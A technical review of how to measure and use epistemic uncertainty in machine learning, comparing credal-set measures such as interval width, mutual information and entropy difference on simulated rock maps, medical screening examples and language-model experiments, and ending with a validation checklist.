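Success in selective prediction is weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, because a model can do well without representing it. The *probly* benchmark compared many methods on ImageNet, using total uncertainty to decide which images to reject. A single network, which does not represent epistemic uncertainty, was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included both second-order distributions and credal sets, which suggests that how the ensemble was built mattered more than the representation. A doctor who wants software to refer the cases it is likely to get wrong can still rely on such a test, since it measures that ability.

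Out-of-distribution detection is closer to detecting missing knowledge. In the same benchmark, deep ensembles and one of the credal methods clearly beat the single network at it. But an unfamiliar input is not necessarily hard to predict. A car photographed with a new kind of camera may be unlike anything in the training data and still obviously be a car. Conversely, a patient with a common combination of symptoms may have a disease whose probability nobody has estimated well.

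Paplhám and colleagues make this difference precise by describing the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs, which ranks each input by how common it is among the unfamiliar inputs divided by how common it is among the familiar ones. This ratio does not involve the labels or the penalty for a wrong prediction, but it does depend on which unfamiliar inputs the researcher chose. A measure's ranking can therefore change with that choice. For models trained on images of clothing, the entropy difference ranked first when the unfamiliar inputs were photographs and fourth when they were house numbers.

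Both tasks also test only the order of the scores, not their size. If a measure gives one case 0.2 and another 0.4, a good result supports that order, but it does not show that epistemic uncertainty is twice as high in the second case or that either number is correct. Checking the numbers requires data with known true probabilities or with labels from many people for each input.

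## Which measures track epistemic uncertainty when the true probabilities are known?

Labels from many people can approximate the true class probabilities of a photograph, but testing epistemic uncertainty directly also requires knowing what a model would have predicted if it had learned from other data of the same kind. A mining company that has drilled 150 holes, for example, would have to pay for another survey to learn what its model would have predicted from a different 150. Jeevankumar and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they set the true probabilities and could draw as many surveys as they liked.

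### Reducible error and estimator spread

Researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean at least two quantities. Reducible error is the squared distance between a model's prediction and the true probabilities, averaged over the data sets the model might have learned from. Estimator spread is the disagreement among models that the same algorithm fits to different data. Jeevankumar and colleagues measure this spread by applying the mutual information formula to these models instead of to the members of an ensemble.

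The two quantities differ because reducible error has two parts. If f(x) is the prediction at location x, f̄(x) its average over data sets and p\*(x) the vector of true probabilities, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - p^*(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{reducible error}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar f(x) - p^*(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \bar f(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

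Spread reflects only the variance. Suppose the true probability of ore at a location is 0.1:

| Predictions of two refits | Reducible error | Estimator spread in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.108 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |

### A simulated map of rock types

The artificial world is a square map. Each class, such as a rock type, has a score at every location, which is the sum of three smooth hills with random positions, widths and heights. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A survey places its drill holes around four random hubs, because holes in real drilling campaigns are clustered. Each hole returns a class drawn at random from the true probabilities at that location.

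Jeevankumar and colleagues build an ensemble by fitting each member to a bootstrap resample of one survey (a sample of the same size, drawn with replacement). They build the reference by keeping the drill holes where they are, drawing new labels from the true probabilities and refitting the same algorithm, and they repeat this 80 times. They then measure how much the model changes by computing the spread of the 80 refits at 784 grid points.

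Each uncertainty measure also ranks the 784 points, and its score is the rank correlation with the reference. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Only the order matters to a company that drills next wherever uncertainty is highest. Each setting has 40 worlds, and within each world all measures use the same ensemble. The whole programme required 51,200 refits, so the ensemble members are small logistic regression models that take milliseconds to fit.

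### From two classes to twenty

With five members and 60 samples per class, the average correlations were:

| Classes | Samples | Average interval width | Mutual information | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.519 | 0.452 | −0.018 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.239 |
| 10 | 600 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.360 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.500 |

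With two classes, the entropy difference had no relation to the reference on average, while the width of the same intervals scored 0.519. The generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision equal the width with two classes, so they would also have scored 0.519.

The correlation varied between worlds even when it averaged about zero. In a second run, with 400 samples for every number of classes, the entropy difference had an average correlation of 0.007 with two classes, but the standard deviation across worlds was 0.25. In many worlds the correlation was therefore moderately positive or negative. This is little help to a user, who can't tell which kind of world the data came from.

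Jeevankumar and colleagues blame the measure's dependence on location, which makes it follow the confidence of the average prediction more than the disagreement among members. Logistic models may be an especially bad case. They add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a given disagreement in log-odds changes the probability most near 0.5. Two members whose log-odds differ by 0.4 might predict 0.45 and 0.55 at one location, and 0.083 and 0.119 at another. Mutual information, the formula behind the reference, is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.003 for the second. The entropy difference ranks the pairs in the opposite order, at 0.007 and 0.114 bits.

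The improvement to 0.500 with twenty classes is harder to interpret because the number of samples also grew tenfold. When the sample stayed at 400, the entropy difference peaked at 0.322 with five classes and fell to 0.233 with twenty. This comparison isn't clean either, because the rarest of the twenty classes had only about one sample on average. The approximate calculation of lower entropy may also account for part of the shortfall. Even when the sample grew, the entropy difference was still 0.35 below width at twenty classes.

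### Few members and many

The contest between width and mutual information was much closer, and it depended on the size of the ensemble. These are the results for two classes and 150 samples:

| Members | Average interval width | Mutual information | Entropy difference | Worlds in which width beat mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.261 | 0.000 | 35 of 40 |
| 3 | 0.421 | 0.347 | −0.036 | 35 of 40 |
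| 5 | 0.475 | 0.416 | −0.052 | 34 of 40 |
| 10 | 0.589 | 0.568 | −0.024 | 27 of 40 |
| 20 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.054 | 20 of 40 |
| 40 | 0.684 | 0.719 | 0.007 | 12 of 40 |

Width had a higher correlation than mutual information, by 0.06 to 0.07, with up to five members. With ten, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with forty, mutual information had the significantly higher correlation. Adding members helped more than changing the measure. Going from five to ten members raised the correlation by 0.11 for width and 0.15 for mutual information.

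Jeevankumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that mutual information is a noisy estimate when there are few members, while width is robust until extreme members start to dominate it. This can't explain width's lead with two members, because both measures then depend on the same two predictions. With two classes, mutual information is then roughly the squared width divided by 5.5 p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction, so the two rankings differ only through p̄. Compared with mutual information, width favours cases where p̄ is near 0.5, and the reference may tend to be high there anyway. Favouring these cases would help more when two members give only a rough idea of the disagreement than when forty give a good one. If this is right, part of width's lead comes from where the predictions lie and not from measuring disagreement better.

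The lead also depends on the experimental settings. In a repeat with five members, it was 0.039 with 150 samples and disappeared with 600. With different settings for the logistic models, it was 0.028, which was not significant. When the members were small neural networks, width was ahead at every ensemble size, with its largest lead, 0.073, at forty members. The reversal at forty members therefore seems specific to the logistic models.

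### Less data and real rocks

Jeevankumar and colleagues thinned a survey of 500 holes in steps down to 100, with two classes and five members. The lead of width over mutual information stayed between 0.04 and 0.07 with no trend, even though the usual argument for credal sets is that data are scarce. Within this range, the small number of members mattered, but the sample size did not.

A check on real data used 40 surveys of 150 samples each, drawn from 1,218 samples in the most densely sampled part of a South Australian geochemical database. The models predicted which of six rock types each sample was from its concentrations of nine elements. Width led mutual information by 0.032 with two members and by 0.011 with five, but trailed it by 0.012 with ten and by 0.059 with forty. All four differences were significant.

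Nobody knows the true class probabilities of real rocks, however, so the reference consisted of 80 refits on bootstrap resamples of each survey. The ensemble members came from the same kind of resample, so the check shows how well a few members predict the disagreement of many, which is easier than predicting error. Jeevankumar and colleagues did not report the entropy difference for these data.

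### How far the simulation carries

All the simulated maps belong to one family of smooth landscapes, while real geology has faults and thin veins. A more important limitation is that Jeevankumar and colleagues graded the measures only against estimator spread. They argue that the results largely carry over to reducible error because the two targets have a rank correlation of 0.761. But they calculated this figure for a single survey design with 300 holes, and measured spread by variance instead of mutual information. The correlation is also too low to support their argument. If width correlates at 0.519 with spread, and spread at 0.761 with error, the correlation between width and error could be anything from −0.16 to 0.95, so it is probably positive, but the published numbers are not enough to show that.

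The target has the same formula as one of the measures being compared, mutual information. Jeevankumar and colleagues reply that this favours neither side because the target concerns refits on new data. That seems fair for small ensembles, where width did best anyway. As members are added, however, the ensemble's mutual information approaches a bootstrap version of the target, while width keeps growing with every extreme member. This may explain some of the reversal at forty members, but it doesn't explain the failure of the entropy difference, because width also uses a different formula from the target.

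*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) keeps the inputs of 13 real tabular data sets and generates the outcomes from known functions with known noise, so both the aleatoric and the epistemic target are known. It warns that an estimate of total uncertainty may correlate with both targets, so a correlation with one does not prove that a measure separates the two. The earlier simulation did not test whether width also follows the noise in the labels.

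Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with images in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They trained one generative model for each of three classes of animal photographs. Each model can generate new images and give the exact probability of generating any image, so Bayes' rule yields the true class probabilities for images drawn from these models. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, one network's average divergence from the true probabilities fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A network of a different design barely improved. The study did not compare credal measures, but its generated images would be a harder test of those measures than smooth maps.

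### When every member makes the same mistake

Width, mutual information and the entropy difference are all close to zero when the members of an ensemble agree, even if they are all wrong. Jeevankumar and colleagues give the example of a survey that never samples a barren granite next to an ore body, so every member extends the ore into the granite in the same way. They also give a medical example, in which an ensemble trained on scans from one hospital is applied to images from a different scanner. In their simulation, shared error seemed to concentrate at the edges of the densely drilled areas, where models have to extrapolate.

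Error shared by all members can also be mistaken for randomness. If a vein is too narrow for the model to represent, every member may predict 0.5 at a spot that certainly contains ore. The entropy measures then give one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even though the outcome is not random and the prediction has a large error.

Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public source links the two.

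More samples from the same places would not correct the error in the granite, but a single hole in the granite might. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to reporting epistemic uncertainty as one number because that number does not show whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

The failure comes from how the ensemble represents ignorance, and no formula applied to its predictions can correct it. A credal set can instead be built from local counts, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. Its intervals would then be wide in the granite, because nobody has drilled there.

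### What should an estimate of epistemic uncertainty aim at?

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty includes bias as well as variance, and that current methods are "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave bias out. It adds that most methods capture only part of the variance. For example, the members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same data set, so the ensemble misses the variance that would come from drawing a different one.

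Their main experiment predicts a number instead of a class. They generated 20 data sets from a known noisy curve and trained 10 networks on each to get a reference for the full variance. With 100 training points, the average variance was 0.041 for the reference, 0.007 for a deep ensemble and 0.006 for a bootstrap ensemble. The noise estimate included the bias, because a network that predicts both a value and its noise learns, on average, the true noise variance plus the squared error of its prediction. If the true variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the estimated noise variance is 0.26.

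Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and assessing bias separately. Assessing bias separately follows from the argument, but the lower-bound interpretation fits ensembles and not every method they tested. In the same experiment, three Bayesian approximations gave variances of 0.079, 2.1 and 4.2, well above the reference. The researchers attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve, but a user who sees only the estimate cannot tell whether that failure occurred.

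Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, partially defends these methods. He calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the mean of that distribution predicts. He proves that the spread of such a model's second-order distributions adds no information about the label beyond the mean, so it cannot reveal bias. He regards this as complementary to the criticism, because such a model can still be trustworthy locally. The condition is weak because it constrains only the mean, so a model that predicts every probability correctly could have any spread and still meet it. Errors within a group can also cancel. If half the inputs in a group have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8, a prediction of 0.5 meets the condition but is off by 0.3 for every input.

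Paplhám and colleagues propose regret as the target, meaning the extra expected loss of the deployed model compared with the best possible prediction. Regret concerns that one model, whereas reducible error is an average over the models that other data would have produced. Regret includes errors that all ensemble members share, because it compares the model with the truth rather than with other members. It also depends on the loss. If a picture shows a cat with probability 0.9 and the model assigns 0.55, the regret is 0.42 bits under log loss but zero under a loss that counts only the chosen class.

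Paplhám and colleagues estimated regret on real images using CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They used the share of labels each class received as a stand-in for its true probability, though these shares describe how people read a blurry picture. They then ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores identified images with high regret. This ranking correlated at only 0.18 with a ranking by how well the methods detected similar but unfamiliar images, and at 0.04 when the unfamiliar images were very different. Two repeats of the regret ranking correlated at 0.93, so chance does not explain the low correlations.

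For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric score identified regret better than the epistemic score. The margin was small except for one method, whose epistemic score did worse than a random order. The aleatoric scores may have done well because true aleatoric uncertainty and true regret had a correlation of 0.87 on these images, so a score for either one will also identify the other fairly well. Separating the two quantities requires images that people find ambiguous but models predict well, or images that people find clear but models predict badly. Paplhám and colleagues found few data sets with enough such images. None of the fourteen methods produces a credal set, so the experiment does not show whether interval width or the entropy difference would identify regret better.

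## Which measure should a deployed model use?

Suppose a hospital screens scans for a disease with an ensemble of five networks, and a radiologist has time to review only some of the cases. For one patient, the networks give the disease probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. For another, they give 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The order of review depends on the measure:

| Measure | Case 1 | Case 2 | Reviewed first |
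|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 0.529 | 0.029 | Case 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.033 | 0.015 | Case 1 |
| Interval width | 0.14 | 0.20 | Case 2 |
| Total entropy | 0.351 | 1 | Case 2 |

The right order depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad, case 2 should come first, because either answer may be wrong with probability 0.6, while in case 1 the answer "healthy" is wrong with probability at most 0.15.

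Now suppose a false alarm is a loss of 1 and a miss is a loss of 9. In case 2, recalling the patient has an expected loss of at most 0.6. In case 1, the expected loss could be as high as 0.99 for a recall and 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 for sending the patient home. The lowest limit we can guarantee in case 1 is therefore 0.99, so case 1 should come first. The order reverses if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. None of the four measures takes this ratio into account, so each gives the right order only for some hospitals.

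### What a fixed threshold does

With a threshold of 0.1 bits on the entropy difference, the model refers case 1 and clears case 2. It also refers a patient whose interval is as narrow as [0, 0.014] and clears one whose interval is as wide as [0.32, 0.68]. Most patients in a screening programme are healthy and most predictions are close to zero, so this threshold could fill the queue with patients whom every network predicts to be healthy.

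Mutual information with a threshold of 0.02 bits also refers only case 1, but the spread it requires varies less with the average prediction. To reach the threshold, the predictions need a standard deviation of about 0.08 when their average is 0.5, and a little under 0.04 when it is 0.05.

With a threshold of 0.15 on width, the model refers case 2 and every other case in which two networks differ by more than 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5 bits on total entropy, it refers every case whose average prediction lies between 0.11 and 0.89. That includes case 2, but if all five networks had predicted 0.5, total entropy would be the same, while width would be zero instead of 0.20.

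A threshold on width does not carry over from one ensemble to another, because adding a member can widen an interval but never narrow it. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the expected width for the same patient is about a third larger with ten members than with five. A hospital can avoid thresholds by reviewing the fifty most uncertain cases each day, but it will still review only fifty if a new scanner makes every prediction doubtful.

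### Abstaining on likely errors

A model should abstain where its expected loss is high, whether the cause is randomness or ignorance, so the decision to abstain should use a measure of total uncertainty. If all that matters is whether the chosen class is correct, a suitable score is one minus the largest lower probability among the classes, which is 0.15 in case 1 and 0.60 in case 2. If errors have unequal costs, the guaranteed cost calculated above replaces this score.

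The score needs only the minimum probability for each class, so it takes almost no computation even with thousands of classes. Ensemble size matters more, because each added member can lower the minimum but never raise it. With many members, a single poor one often determines the score, so one minus the highest average probability is the safer choice.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

The generalized Hartley measure did best at this task in the benchmarks, and it is practical for up to about ten classes. With more classes, average width and mutual information are substitutes that take little computation.

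In their paper on the credal wrapper, Wang and colleagues use a shortcut to compute the entropy difference. They keep the most likely classes separate and merge the rest into one class with its own lower and upper probability, so a problem with 1,000 classes might shrink to one with ten. The same merger would make the Hartley measure practical to compute. But merging classes can raise or lower either measure, so a developer should first check on a smaller problem that it preserves the ranking.

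All these scores depend on the members disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. If the members all make the same error, it is better to use a score based on how much training data lies near the input.

### Choosing data to label

Here the aim is to find inputs whose labels would change the model, and inputs with noisy labels waste the budget. Jeevankumar and colleagues recommend interval width for ensembles with fewer than about ten members and few classes. With larger ensembles or more classes, they find mutual information at least as good, and they advise against the entropy difference in two-class problems. They also timed the measures on 784 locations, in milliseconds:

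| Step | 2 classes | 5 classes | 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an ensemble of five small models | 24 | 37 | 65 |
| Average interval width | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Mutual information | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Entropy difference | 247 | 320 | 510 |

With two classes, computing the entropy difference took ten times as long as building the ensemble. Whichever measure a team chooses, five networks take about five times as much computation as one.

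How a team obtains its ensemble members can matter more than whether it uses interval width or mutual information. Jeevankumar and colleagues also tried a lower-compute ensemble that runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. For two classes, the mutual information of twenty such runs had a rank correlation of 0.380 with the reference, compared with 0.416 for five separately fitted models.

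### Acting under worst-case risk

Some users care more about avoiding disasters than about average performance. A common criterion is the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share τ of cases, such as the worst 5 percent. Minimising it requires predictions that are less confident than the true probabilities. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, where only log loss above 0.5 nats counts. The best prediction is then (0.61, 0.39). At 0.61 the loss for the likely class is exactly 0.5, so raising that probability further would bring no benefit and would increase the loss for the other class.

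This calculation assumes that someone knows the true probabilities. Löhr and colleagues replace them with a credal set Q and choose the prediction p that does best against the least favourable distribution in the set:

$$\min_{p}\; \max_{q \in Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\max(\ell(p, y) - v,\, 0)\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss and v is the threshold above which losses count. A smaller τ goes with a higher threshold.

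If τ is 1, every loss counts, and under log loss the rule selects the distribution with the highest entropy in the set. The resulting prediction is 0.15 for case 1 and 0.5 for case 2. Upper entropy is therefore a natural score here, although the distribution that attains it is more useful than the entropy value. With a miss weighted ninefold, the prediction of 0.15 leads to a recall in case 1 because it is above the cutoff of 0.1.

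As τ approaches zero, the rule guards against every class that the set doesn't completely rule out. Under log loss it would then predict 0.5 for both patients and for anyone else whose upper probability is neither 0 nor 1, which would make screening pointless.

Löhr and colleagues report that their method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, on shifted data and in reinforcement learning, but slightly reduced average performance. Adding members to the set makes it less likely to miss a dangerous possibility but makes the rule more pessimistic. The number of classes has little effect on computation time, because fast algorithms find the distribution with the highest entropy.

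### Reporting the interval

A deployed model does not have to reduce its credal set to one number. With two classes it can show the interval itself, or the width together with a check on whether one class dominates, meaning that its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of the other. The combination distinguishes situations that either part alone would confuse:

| Interval for the disease | Width | Dominant class | Interpretation |
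|---|---|---|---|
| [0.01, 0.15] | 0.14 | Healthy | The more likely answer is clear, but the risk is uncertain |
| [0.40, 0.60] | 0.20 | None | Better knowledge could change the answer |
| [0.49, 0.51] | 0.02 | None | The outcome is close to a coin toss, and more data of the same kind will hardly help |
| [0.55, 0.95] | 0.40 | Disease | The more likely answer is clear, but the risk is very uncertain |

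When one kind of error is worse than the other, the interval doesn't determine which of the two actions to take if it contains the cutoff between them. With a cutoff of 0.1, this happens in case 1 but not in case 2.

With more classes, the model can return every class that no other class dominates. This list is sometimes longer than necessary. Suppose two members predict (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The first class is more likely than the second under both members and every mixture of them, but their intervals, [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], overlap, so the second class stays on the list. Comparing the two classes' probabilities within each member removes the second class.

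Manchingal and colleagues, in their work on credal language models, also give a rule that accounts for the harm of a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and abstention 0, an answer with probability q has expected value q − κ(1 − q). This is non-negative when q is at least κ/(1 + κ), so the model answers only if the lower probability reaches that threshold. In case 1, "healthy" has a lower probability of 0.85, which is enough if κ is at most 5.7. In case 2, the lower probability is 0.40, which is enough only if κ is at most 0.67. The rule treats all errors alike, so a screening programme would still have to distinguish misses from false alarms.

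### Coverage and width

No measure can correct for a badly built credal set. If the set leaves out the true distribution, a small width is falsely reassuring, and if the set is much too large, its width gives little information about the case.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* evaluates predicted sets by their coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true distribution lies in the predicted set, and efficiency is one minus the average interval width. The paper describes a trade-off in which enlarging every set can raise coverage but lowers efficiency. For example, a model that always returns the set of all distributions has perfect coverage and zero efficiency.

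*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the sum of two penalties, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label to the closest distribution in the set and λ times the generalized Hartley measure. The choice of λ can decide which model scores better. With two classes, a model that always returns [0, 1] scores λ on every case, while a precise model that correctly gives one class a probability of 0.9 scores 0.47 bits on average. If λ is 0.4, the model that always returns [0, 1] has the lower penalty and is ranked first. A developer should therefore fix λ in advance, according to how harmful vague answers are, and not tune it to favour a model.

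A single outlying network can greatly increase both measures. If a sixth network gives the patient in case 1 a probability of 0.90, the interval width rises from 0.14 to 0.89 and mutual information from 0.03 to 0.39 bits. Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 method that discards outlying predictions. Dropping the highest and lowest of the original five would narrow the interval in case 1 to [0.02, 0.10]. However, the outlier may be the only network that detected the tumour. It is safer to exclude a network because it fits the data poorly overall than because it gives an outlying prediction for one patient.

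### How recent methods build credal sets

The relative likelihood rule keeps a model if the probability it gives to the training labels, divided by the probability the best model gives them, is at least α. With α = 0.5, a model's total log loss can exceed the best model's by at most 1 bit, which is an average of 0.0001 bits per example over 10,000 training examples. Finding varied models that meet this limit usually requires training many models.

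Decalibration avoids the retraining. It takes one trained classifier and adds a constant to the score of one class, for all inputs at once, until the predictions no longer pass the likelihood test. The largest and smallest permitted constants give the upper and lower probability of that class. If a constant t takes a prediction p to its limit, the limit is

$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{t}}.$$

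With limits of t = ±0.5, a prediction of 0.5 becomes [0.38, 0.62] and a prediction of 0.05 becomes [0.03, 0.08]. The method is fast enough for large pretrained models. But the limits are the same for every input, so two inputs with the same prediction always get the same intervals. Interval width can't separate a familiar but ambiguous scan from an unfamiliar one if the classifier gives both a probability of 0.5.

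Löhr and colleagues address this weakness by building the set from nearby training examples. They compare inputs by the network's internal representation, give closer examples more weight, and add up the weights to get the local evidence e. The set contains every distribution whose divergence from the local class frequencies is at most ln(1/α)/e. If the local examples are evenly split between two classes and α is 0.5, the interval for each class's probability is [0.32, 0.68] with evidence of 10 and [0.44, 0.56] with evidence of 100. The set is wider where training data are scarce, even if an ensemble's members would agree there. The method fails if the network represents an unfamiliar scan like a familiar one.

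Conformal methods are designed to achieve coverage. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) describes a method for building sets that should contain the true distribution with high probability while being as small as possible. The method needs examples with known label probabilities, such as the shares of many human labels. The version in *probly* reserves 20 percent of these examples, measures the total variation distance between each prediction and the human labels, and uses a quantile of these distances as the radius of the set around every new prediction. For 90 percent coverage with 99 reserved examples, the radius would be the 90th smallest distance.

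The coverage guarantee holds only on average, over inputs that resemble the calibration data. Even when coverage is good, a fixed radius makes interval width nearly useless for choosing which cases to review. With a radius of 0.1, predictions of 0.3 and 0.5 both get intervals 0.2 wide, even if epistemic uncertainty is much higher for one of them.

In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) turn credal sets into sets of labels. If the credal sets contain the true distributions, their method reaches the desired coverage for each input with label sets that are as small as possible on average. If this isn't guaranteed, they use calibration data with known label probabilities to adjust the label sets so that coverage reaches the desired level with high probability.

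Robust training changes the ensemble's members instead. In their paper on distributionally robust ensembles, Wang and colleagues train each network on a different share of the hardest examples. With five networks, the shares are evenly spaced from 50 to 100 percent. In a batch of 128 images, the first network learns from the 64 with the highest loss and the last from all 128. The hard examples may belong to groups that are rare in training but common in deployment. Emphasizing them can prepare an ensemble for a different mix of familiar kinds of patients, but it doesn't supply kinds of scan that are missing from the training data.

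### Probability intervals for language models

Manchingal and colleagues tested credal sets on three language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They gave each model five adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. The adapters differed in size, learning rate and training sample. Each model gave a single answer only if that answer dominated all others, and otherwise returned a list.

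On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a single answer to 73 to 91 percent of questions, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were right. For open-ended questions, Manchingal and colleagues compared scores from the same adapters. These are the AUROC values for Gemma-2-9B, for detecting wrong answers and for detecting that someone had replaced the passage containing the answer:

| Score | CoQA, wrong answers | CoQA, replaced passage | TriviaQA, wrong answers | TriviaQA, replaced passage |
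|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the lower probability | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.882 |
| Total entropy | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.683 |
| Mutual information | 0.723 | 0.854 | 0.787 | 0.723 |

Mutual information was the weakest detector of wrong answers, as expected, since it leaves out randomness. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, however, it was the best detector of replaced passages.

When the passage was wrong, the share of CoQA questions that got a single answer fell from 31–48 percent to 4–8 percent. The program writes out only some of the possible answers and adds the probability of all the others to every upper bound. With the wrong passage, the adapters spread their probability over many answers that the program never wrote out, so the intervals widened. This explains more of the drop than disagreement among the adapters does. A wide interval for open-ended text can therefore reflect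 an incomplete search as well as missing knowledge.

Manchingal and colleagues note that their rule has no threshold to tune. But the number and variety of adapters act like a threshold, because adding adapters widens the intervals and reduces the number of single answers. The rule also does not detect danger. Gemma gave a single answer to 97 percent of harmful requests, because all five adapters agreed on refusing, and to 38 percent of harmless ones.

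One can also ask a language model for the intervals. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, for a lower and an upper probability for each answer. Their uncertainty score was one minus the sum of the lower probabilities. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, it detected Gemini's errors with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.733 for Gemini's ordinary stated confidence. For GPT-5 the values were almost equal, at 0.862 and 0.859. The score ignores the upper probabilities, so these results do not test the width of the stated intervals.

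A more direct test used a puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to use examples to infer a rule for scrambling letters. Yang and colleagues made some letters lowercase at random, which added noise that no number of examples could remove. The interval score stayed roughly constant as this noise increased, and it fell along with the error rate as the model saw more examples. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, although the puzzle is far simpler than most questions people ask.

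Achara and colleagues examined which words in medical questions determine the width. They used two language models that assign probability to groups of answers. On 100 questions per model, blanking out the words their method ranked highest changed the width more than blanking out random words. This confirms that the words affect the width, but not that they are medically relevant. A similar check could show whether a model's uncertainty depends on the order of the answers.

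### Validating a measure

A team can check a measure in six steps, four of them before release:

1. Write down the decision and the cost of each error, and choose two or three candidate measures that suit them. Fix the number of members and the method for building the set, and compute all the candidates from the same predictions.
2. Try the candidates on made-up cases, including the two screening patients, five members that all predict 0.5, and an ensemble with one faulty member. Reject any measure whose ranking would be unacceptable in practice.
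3. Test on data that differ from the training data in the way that deployment will, such as scans from another hospital. In the rock samples of Jeevankumar and colleagues, an ensemble's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 0.62 when they split the samples at random but only 0.40 when they held out whole areas.
4. Set the threshold on these data, and record the share of cases it refers and the error rate among the others. If the team can get labels from many people for some inputs, it should also check coverage. If it can simulate the data, it can refit the model on new samples and see whether the measure is high where predictions change.
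5. After release, track the share of referred cases and have experts check a random sample of the cases that the model did not refer. This is the only step that can reveal errors all members share. If 300 such cases contain no error, the error rate among them is probably below 1 percent.
6. Repeat the third and fourth steps after any change to the members, the list of classes or the equipment that produces the inputs, because an old threshold may then refer a very different share of cases.
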